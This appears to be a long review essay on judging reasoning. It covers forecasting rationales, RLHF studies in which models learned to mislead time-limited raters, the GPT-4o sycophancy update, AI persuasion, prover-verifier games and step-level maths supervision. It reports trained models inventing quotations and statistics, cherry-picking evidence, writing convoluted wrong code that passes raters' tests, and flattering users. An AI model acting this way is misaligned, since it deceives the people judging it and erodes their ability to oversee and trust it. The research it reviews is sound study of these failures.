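Several features of rationales can help identify good forecasters. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues closely studied two of them in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, a manuscript published in 2022 as *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* One was the use of *comparison classes*, or sets of similar past events. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile, one forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another used a comparison class, noting when the last such launch had happened. The other feature was *dialectical complexity*,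 which means weighing opposing views (using "however" more) instead of listing reasons on one side (using "moreover" more).

Among 485 paid online workers who wrote 27,507 rationales, the correlation with accuracy was 0.18 for comparison classes, 0.20 for dialectical complexity and 0.12 for word count. The correlations were stronger in the four-season tournament, which had 69,263 rationales and 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters, at 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. These are small to medium effects.

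The length of forecasters' justifications also helps to predict their skill. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters in their data and found that the best wrote significantly longer justifications, in more complex language. But the fourth-season figures from Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues suggest that getting people to write more would not make them more accurate. The table covers trained forecasters who made at least ten forecasts with rationales. Accuracy is in standard deviations from the average forecaster, and higher is better.

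| What people answered for | Words per rationale, working alone | Accuracy, working alone | Words per rationale, in teams | Accuracy, in teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46 | 0.01 | 54 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy and process | 58 | 0.09 | 68 | 0.22 |
| Process | 62 | 0.00 | 73 | 0.18 |

People held accountable only for their process wrote about a third more than people held accountable only for accuracy, but were no more accurate. Even after adjusting for length, process accountability increased the use of comparison classes about as much as training did. When the researchers analyzed all four seasons together, they estimated that process accountability improved accuracy slightly, by 0.04, compared with 0.09 for training.

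A measure can predict skill and still be a bad thing to reward. Suppose, for example, that an hour of research adds one point to both a forecaster's accuracy and the readers' rating, while an hour of writing adds two points to the rating and nothing to accuracy. One forecaster has five hours and another has ten. When rewarded for accuracy, each spends an hour on writing and the rest on research. Their accuracy scores are 4 and 9, and their ratings are 6 and 11. Suppose that when rewarded for ratings, each spends half the time writing. Their ratings rise to 7.5 and 15, but their accuracy falls to 2.5 and 5.

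Both forecasters got worse when the reward changed, but readers prefer the more accurate one under either reward. Checking the ratings against accuracy would therefore suggest that the ratings worked, because that correlation compares people who face the same reward and doesn't measure how a new incentive changes what each person does. This is a plausible explanation for how Chang and colleagues found both that accurate forecasters wrote more useful rationales and that rewarding useful rationales did not produce the most accurate forecasts. It isn't established, because they didn't record how people spent their time.

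If this explanation is right, adding accuracy to the reward should help, because cutting back on research then lowers the reward. The hybrid group's results fit this prediction. Its members got most of the process group's advantage in ratings and persuasion, and individually they were as accurate as the outcome group. Another option is to reward accuracy and rationales separately, as a recent tournament at the research organisation RAND did. According to RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, one person had the top accuracy score from May through September and another wrote the best rationale in September.

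### Rationales scored by language models

Language models can now score rationales far more cheaply than people can. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 55,463 of the tournament's rationales 0, 1 or 2 on each of 60 patterns, such as statistical reasoning and oversimplification. This cost about $400. The researchers then used past forecasts to weight each pattern for predicting accuracy.

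This combined score produced the 0.23 correlation for single forecasts, compared with 0.07 for human ratings. For forecasters, the correlations were 0.50 for the combined score and 0.40 for human ratings, a difference that could be due to chance. Both measures were more useful for identifying weak forecasts than the best ones.

The comparison was uneven because GPT-4o saw each forecaster's probability and the human readers did not. One of the most heavily weighted patterns was whether the rationale fitted the forecast. The researchers also used known results to set the weights, but did not adjust the readers' ratings in this way. The combined score is therefore partly based on scored accuracy. It suggests that rationales contain more information about accuracy than readers used, but not that a language model asked for its opinion would be a better judge than a person.

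GPT-4o's training data might also have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015. To rule this out as an explanation, the researchers applied the same weights to 42,809 rationales from a newer study, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations held up fairly well, at 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. Human ratings did slightly better than the weights on single forecasts, at 0.19, but worse on forecasters, at 0.33. It's hard to say why the ratings did better than in the older study. The newer study asked readers how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecasts, but it also used different questions, forecasters and answer formats. Readers still tended to rate longer rationales higher, with a correlation of 0.53 between rating and length.

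Other researchers check a model judge against human ratings instead of outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, which tests how well language models forecast and also has a model judge rate their reasoning from 1 to 5. On a sample of 170 events, more than 94% of human ratings were within one point of the judge's. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a judge that gave every response a 4 would be within one point of any human rating from 3 to 5. A judge that matched human readers perfectly would also share their preference for long rationales.

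## Models trained to win human approval

Readers' ratings were a poor guide to whether a particular forecast was right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval and then tested whether people could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

When a model is trained to win human approval, three rewards can be distinguished: true correctness, which is what the developer wants; the verdict of a person with limited time; and an automatic stand-in for that verdict, usually a reward model. Only the stand-in affects training.

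A model can sometimes get a higher score from the stand-in for human judges by writing text that any person would reject, such as a barely readable summary. Developers can catch this by reading a few outputs. A weakness that the stand-in learned from those judges is harder to notice, because the developers may share it.

### The reading and programming tasks

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with 34 tests each on average. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

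The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. Both were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two reward models to stand in for human raters. One learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY passages. The other, a general model, learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they based the reward on a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests, and 0 to the rest. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and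 0.63 between two raters' verdicts.

The final raters were 35 people with experience of close reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge a reading answer and ten to judge a program. They could consult the passage or run their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For each task they judged outputs on 250 questions, without knowing whether the model had produced an output before or after reinforcement learning.

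### More approval, hardly any more accuracy

Approval rose under all three rewards, while correctness barely changed. In the table, the error rate is how often raters accepted a wrong output or rejected a right one. The last column gives the false positive rate, which is how often raters accepted outputs on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
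|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Guessing at random gives an error rate of 50%, so raters would have done better to ignore the arguments of the model trained on the task-specific reward. The 6-point rise in its approval understates the damage. If the share of right answers stayed the same, raters would have accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones per 100 outputs.

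The raters put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Most raters made more errors after the model was trained (71% to 90%, depending on the reward), so the result was not due to a few gullible people. This is less certain for programming, where the result depends on only ten people.

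### How wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsense or unrelated to the answer. After training, it included plausible statistics and quotations that appeared to support the model's choice. The trained model also cherry-picked real lines from the passage. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the flaw in its argument. The trained model defended the same answer throughout and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

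Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas those from the untrained model typically failed the first test. The trained model also split its code into fewer named parts and used more complicated loops and conditions. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests instead. In one case, raters easily found the mistake in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

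The programming reward came from an automatic check with very weak tests, and weak tests cause problems even when no person is judging. Wen and colleagues chose those tests to resemble the ones raters write, so it isn't very surprising that the model's programs also passed the raters' tests. The result still matters because real raters, with ten minutes and freedom to test whatever they liked, did not do much better than the automatic check.

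The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code. On these programs, the method did little better than chance.

### Rewarding true correctness instead

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on true correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. Raters' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than it had when the models were trained on stand-ins for human approval.

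On the reading task, this reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so nothing pushed the model to write better arguments. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure, which the researchers counted as not approving. On programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better. The scored reward therefore misled people less, but on the reading task it gave them little help in deciding whether to believe a correct answer.

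### A problem with the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found two serious problems in its code. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models also never received the passage, and scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

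The reading model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. The reading model could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 couldn't take in such long texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. So most of the gain came from providing the full text. Even with the shortened passages,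 accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so that part of the original result depended on the older model or its prompt.

Wen and colleagues replied to critics that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real raters also have limited time and information. Someone with three minutes to judge a claim about a 4,000-word text does face those limits, but can still look up a suspicious quotation. A reward model without the passage can't do this, so it can't penalise an invented quotation. A developer training a model to answer questions about a text would also normally let it read the text.

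Chandna and colleagues used no human raters, so their rerun can't show whether training made wrong answers more convincing. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue more persuasively than before training in the other 28% of cases. They also tested only one of the three settings. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. These problems are milder than those in the reading experiment, so the programming result is more reliable.

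Together, the two studies suggest that approval training improves accuracy when the model can find the right answer and the judge has enough information to recognise it. Without those conditions, training can teach the model to persuade instead. Neither study shows how often large commercial models are trained without them. The Llama 3.1 model that Chandna and colleagues used was newer than Llama 2, but it was also small.

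### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had made several changes at once, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear).

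Before the launch, the company's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the users' approval, and it chose the latter. It later called this "the wrong call". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

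This happened in a real commercial product, so it usefully adds to the laboratory work, but it is much weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI changed several things together, described its explanation as an early assessment, and did not quantify how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. Flattery is also a different failure from a convincing wrong answer to a question about a text. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions has led to problems, but they argue that feedback from annotators differs in an important way. An annotator usually rates answers to someone else's question, and so has less reason to reward flattery.

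In this case, the same kind of approval helped shape the model and then helped justify its release. A developer who trains a model on people's reactions needs some other measure to tell whether the training worked.

### Choosing replies that change people's minds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured persuasion and accuracy in the same conversations. In the study, 19 language models tried to change the opinions of 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A language model with web search then checked the models' factual claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

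To make some models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This applies less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning because it only selects among replies the model would have written anyway.

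Hackenburg and colleagues tested this method on two open models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. On average, this small intervention moved people's opinions by a further 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

The researchers also trained the same two models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but had no reliable effect on persuasion. Training on persuasive examples therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

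The gap was larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version, which came out before the sycophantic update, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had trained the two versions differently, but the researchers could not see how, so they could not tie the loss of accuracy to any particular reward.

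Models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with facts and figures, and the settings that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. The inaccuracy itself probably did not persuade people, because when the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Under the most persuasive combination of settings, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The averages across all settings were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

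These models were told to persuade, whereas the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment were supposed to answer correctly. The persuasion study is therefore good evidence that selecting for success at changing people's minds can reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence about models trained to be helpful.

### Would better judges solve the problem?

Defenders of human feedback can reply that these failures come from poor judging, which developers can improve. In the reading task, for example, careful human judgment was good enough to supply the answer key, which came from panels of three to five people who worked without a time limit.

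More time is not always enough, though. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit either, but they couldn't read the whole passage. Reading each passage carefully would have taken about 15 minutes, five times as long as Wen and colleagues' raters had. Developers who need many thousands of ratings have a strong reason to settle for quicker ones.

Experts may notice things that ordinary users miss, as some of OpenAI's testers did, but that helps only if the developer gives their doubts enough weight. Developers can also give raters help from AI. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) found that people noticed flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance for raters has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, although the OpenAI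 study did.

The mistakes a model makes also change during training, while the judge stays the same. Even if raters catch nearly every kind of mistake at the start, training favours the kinds they miss.

### Training solutions to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with this by retraining the judge as the model improved. A large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems. A much weaker model, the *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. In the main runs, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

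The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included these wrong solutions, so old tricks became less effective. They hoped that correct solutions would also become easy for people to check.

The reward compared each solution's verifier score with the average for that problem. In the helpful role, a correct solution scoring 0.8 above the average earned +0.8, and a wrong one with the same score earned −0.8. Any solution at or below the average earned −1, even a correct one. A correct solution with a below-average score could therefore earn less than a wrong one scoring slightly above average. The researchers chose this rule because putting correctness first had worked less well in training.

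In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each of the prover's solutions was correct. They did this reliably for solutions written before reinforcement learning. When a prover was trained only to get correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right, and people made nearly twice as many errors when checking them. When training included the verifier, the helpful solutions ended up as easy to check as they had been at the start.

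The method improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the method and 80% for rewarding correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. The reward rule probably contributed to the loss, since it penalised correct solutions that the verifier scored as unconvincing.

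Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, which is close to ordinary training on a reward model. They stopped each round once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the results generally delayed this drop in accuracy, and eventually some verifiers prevented it for a full run. People's ability to check the solutions did not improve significantly, but the researchers say their test of this had design flaws.

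The full method needs an answer key because the verifier learns from solutions already marked right or wrong. It combines a scored signal with a judged one, and can't be applied directly to questions where human opinion is the only available measure. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way might also write checkable solutions to such questions, but they trained on only one set of maths problems and did not test this.

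They also suggest avoiding the loss of accuracy by having one model find the answer in whatever way works best and another write it up clearly. Kim and Lee built such a system. Their solver, trained only on correct answers, got 57.0% of test problems right. A separate "translator" then rewrote its solutions for a weak verifier to check, and accuracy barely changed, at 56.9%. Their version of the original method reached only 22.3%, but this is a weak comparison because the method was far more accurate in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Lee noticed that the translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

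Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver, which happened 99.8% of the time. A faithful translation's steps can still be completely different from the solver's. A reader could use the translation to check the answer but might learn very little about how the solver found it.

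## Maths models trained on final answers or on checked steps

The verifiers in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment judged each solution as a whole. A person who checks a solution line by line and marks the first error gives much more specific feedback. This is slow and expensive, so developers want to know whether it produces better models than an answer key does. DeepMind ran an experiment to test this in 2022 and OpenAI ran another in 2023, and at first glance their results seem to disagree.

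### Grade-school problems at DeepMind

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They started with a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained it on 7,118 problems and tested it on 1,319.

The researchers taught the model to solve the problems in two main ways. The more process-based way was to train it to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. In the more outcome-based way, the model saw only five worked examples, then wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle several times. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which only the answer counts. It needs very little human input, because an answer is one to four tokens long and a written solution is hundreds.

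The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model. The *answer-trained* reward model predicted, after each step of a solution, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The *step-trained* reward model predicted whether every step so far was correct. It learned from annotators who marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that contains a false statement or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Marking takes some skill even at this level of maths. To qualify, applicants had to find the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 did.

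In the tests, the model again wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers picked one. Without a reward model, they chose the most common final answer by majority vote. With a reward model, they added up the scores of the solutions that gave each answer, chose the answer with the highest total, and took the highest-scoring solution that gave it. In some runs, a reward model also replaced the answer key during training.

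The researchers measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of test problems a model got wrong. *Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems where the solution contains at least one wrong step. To estimate trace error, pairs of raters checked each model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly.

### Similar answers, different steps

The table gives the main results. The range beside each trace error shows how much that figure depends on the raters. The lower end counts only solutions that both raters marked as wrong, and the upper end counts those that at least one rater did.

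| What the model learned from | How the researchers picked a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers only | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human-written solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
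| Human-written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human-written solutions, then right answers | Answer-trained reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Five examples, then the answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human-written solutions, then the answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
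| Human-written solutions, then the step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

In the first two rows, final-answer error differs by only 1.2 percentage points, or about 16 problems out of 1,319. For someone who needs only the answer, the method that needs less labelling did almost as well. But the model trained on right answers had much more trace error. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model multiplied correctly to get 12, but explained the last step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". Its training did not discourage this mistake, because the final answer was right.

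Uesato and colleagues summarise the difference as a trace error of 12.4% for the best model trained directly on answers, against 3.8% for their best process-based method. The 12.4% applies only to models that never learned from the human-written solutions. A model that first imitated those solutions and then trained on right answers had a trace error of 3.7%, about the same as the step-trained methods. So imitating human-written solutions first seems to have mattered at least as much as the step labels.

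The ranges are also very wide. At the lower end, the comparison is 2.1% against 0.5%, or about four solutions against one. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions had no mistakes, so even careless raters would have agreed often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), was only 0.34. The researchers published five randomly chosen trace errors, and they thought one of those solutions was fine and that an annotator had rejected it because of a blank line. The direction of the result is believable because it appears both with and without a reward model, but its size is quite uncertain.

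Fewer bad steps may also make it easier to tell when a model is likely to be wrong. When the model that imitated human solutions could skip the 30% of problems where the step-trained reward model scored its solution lowest, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold drop. The error of the model trained on right answers only fell about threefold.

### How answer labels taught a model about steps

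Most surprisingly, Uesato and colleagues found that the answer-trained reward model's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. In a six-step solution that goes wrong at step four and ends in the wrong answer, for example, the answer-based labels mark all six steps incorrect, while the step labels mark only the last three incorrect.

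Part of this pattern is almost unavoidable. A reward model given only three good steps can't predict that the fourth will be bad. Its best guess is "correct", which matches the step label but not the answer label. But the researchers repeated the comparison on the last step alone, where the two labels differ only if a right answer follows a wrong step, and found the same pattern. That comparison used 162 solutions, so there can't have been many such cases.

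The researchers' explanation is that the reward model learned to check steps because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the right answer independently. In support of this, trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4% when they used the answer-trained reward model to pick solutions. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so the reward model must have been doing more than spotting wrong answers.

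This may also explain why training on the answer-trained reward model's scores worked better than training on the answer key. For models that started from five examples, using the scores instead of the key reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% and final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8%. The reward model was an imperfect copy of the key, so its scores would be unlikely to work better unless they also penalised bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

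### Competition problems at OpenAI

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first released in May 2023) used MATH, a much harder set of problems from mathematics competitions. Its labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, around 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues had. They labelled each step positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful).

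A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The researchers didn't want to pay people to label obvious mistakes, so they mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that had wrong final answers. The reward model must have misrated at least one step in each of these. Using smaller models, the researchers estimated that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Labellers stopped at the first mistake, as in the DeepMind experiment. Both kinds of feedback therefore show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is.

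To compare whole solutions, the researchers multiplied the step scores, which are the reward model's probabilities that each step is correct. The product estimates the chance that every step is correct. The table shows this calculation, with made-up step scores, for three solutions to the earlier problem of the $40 shirt with 25% off and then a further 20% off.

| Solution | Step scores | Product |
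|---|---|---|
| "A quarter off leaves $30. A fifth off that leaves $24." | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95 |
| "25% and 20% make 45% off. 45% of 40 is 18, so the shirt costs $22." | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.09 |
| "A quarter of 40 is 12, which leaves 30. A fifth off that leaves $24." | 0.05, 0.97 | 0.05 |

One bad step gives a solution a low score, even when the answer is right, as in the third row. An average would penalise a bad step less and would give the second solution 0.50. But the product puts long solutions at a disadvantage. Ten steps that each score 0.95 give only 0.60.

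For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions, and three methods each picked one. The step-trained reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems, the answer-trained reward model for 72.4%, and majority vote for 69.6%. The gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions grew, perhaps because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look right.

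The researchers also tested the methods on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question. The step-trained reward model scored 72.9%, the answer-trained one 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the answer-trained model did worse than majority vote.

### A fairer comparison with smaller models

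The main result compares two reward models trained on very different data. The step-trained model was trained mostly on convincing wrong solutions, and the answer-trained model on 100 ordinary solutions per problem, a training set about ten times as large. Each was the best version the researchers could build, but the difference in their results could come from the choice of solutions as well as the kind of label.

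They therefore ran a controlled comparison on models with about 200 times less pretraining computation. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large step-trained reward model provided labels instead. They trained three sets of small reward models on the same solutions, with between 1 and 200 per problem. The first set learned from the large model's label for each step, the second from only its label for each whole solution, and the third from the result of checking the final answer.

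The models trained on step labels picked correct answers most often at every training set size. Among the rest, models trained on the large reward model's verdicts did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues explain that a final-answer check marks solutions as correct even when they reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which trains the small reward model to accept such reasoning.

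Step labels helped here by locating mistakes and by not rewarding lucky answers. The researchers thought that MATH exaggerates the problem of lucky answers, so they considered the large reward model's verdicts the fairer baseline. Step labels still beat that baseline. This experiment is better evidence than the larger one because only the labels change, but it relies on a model's imitation of human labels.

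### Why the results seem to disagree

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that step labels made little difference to final answers, while Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear gain. The DeepMind test closest to OpenAI's compared two reward models, each paired with a model trained to imitate human solutions. Final-answer error was 14.8% with the reward model trained on answers and 14.1% with the one trained on steps, a very small gain in the same direction as OpenAI's.

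The results probably differ mainly because of the amount of labelling, which is the explanation Lightman and colleagues favour. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, too few to train a reward model on steps from scratch, so they started from the answer-trained one and adjusted it slightly. It is therefore not very surprising that the two models made similar choices. Grade-school problems also have few steps and leave less room for improvement, and a reward model has less chance to make a difference when it chooses from 96 solutions than from 1,860.

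The experiments also tested different things. Lightman and colleagues trained only the judge and didn't use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. They scored the judge's choices by the final answer alone, so they didn't measure how many right answers came with bad steps. Uesato and colleagues did train the solution-writing model. Reinforcement learning produced similar final-answer error rates with the step-trained reward model (12.9%) and the answer-trained one (12.7%).

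OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, blurred this distinction by saying that process supervision directly teaches a model to reason in ways that people approve of. That might happen if developers used such a reward model in training, but this experiment did not. OpenAI also argued that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax" in maths. An alignment tax is the performance lost in making a model safer, so a negative one means that the safer method also performs better. The results support the performance half of that claim, though OpenAI said it didn't know whether they would carry over to other subjects.

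A small experiment shows why training the solver needs a separate test. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using a program that rewarded either the right answer or the proportion of steps that matched calculations in the reference solution. Accuracy was 63.7% with step rewards and 53.8% with answer rewards. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% of the other model's, although the abstract says that step rewards made the steps more valid. The step-rewarded model wrote longer solutions that sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves. The evidence is weak because the sample is small and only one tiny model was tested, but it shows that steps can each match the reference while the argument as a whole gets worse.

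### Correct steps and useful steps

Human annotators labelled the steps in both main experiments, but they looked for mistakes, while the forecasting tournament's readers rated usefulness. The annotators would accept a correct solution padded with trivial steps but fault a clear explanation for an arithmetic slip, however much a student might learn from it.

Both experiments show what happens when people check reasoning for mistakes in a subject where mistakes are fairly clear, so neither is evidence for rewarding reasoning that readers like. On the solutions used for training, annotators agreed about the first wrong step 92% of the time, after the researchers removed the least reliable annotators. A forecaster's claim that sanctions will start to hurt by spring is hard to check in the same way, because nobody knows yet whether it is true.

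### Step labels without people

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels, so most later researchers have looked for a substitute. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between the accuracy of labels and the ease of producing them in large numbers. The usual substitute is the Monte Carlo roll-out, which labels a step by how often solutions continued from it reach the correct answer.

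In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team labelled solution steps automatically on a large scale, with disappointing results. They had a model finish each solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. They then compared reward models trained on these labels with ones trained on a language model's judgements of the same solutions and ones trained on OpenAI's human labels.

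They used two tests. In the first, the reward model picked the best of eight solutions, and a program checked the chosen solution's final answer. In the second, ProcessBench, a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or say that there isn't one. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, and is low if either is low. For example, one reward model approved 95% of the sound solutions in the hardest set of problems but found the mistake in only 4% of the flawed ones, so it scored 7.7 out of 100.

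| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers when picking from eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-outs | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The reward model trained on human labels was the best at finding mistakes, with less than a third of the data. On picking solutions, the order was reversed, and majority vote beat all three models at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the solution-picking test wrongly favours lenient reward models, because models often reach right answers through flawed steps, especially on hard problems. A strict reward model gains nothing by marking those solutions down, while a lenient one picks them and scores well. Among ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps, the reward model trained on human labels caught the mistake 38% of the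 time on average, compared with 4% for one trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier public set of roll-out labels.

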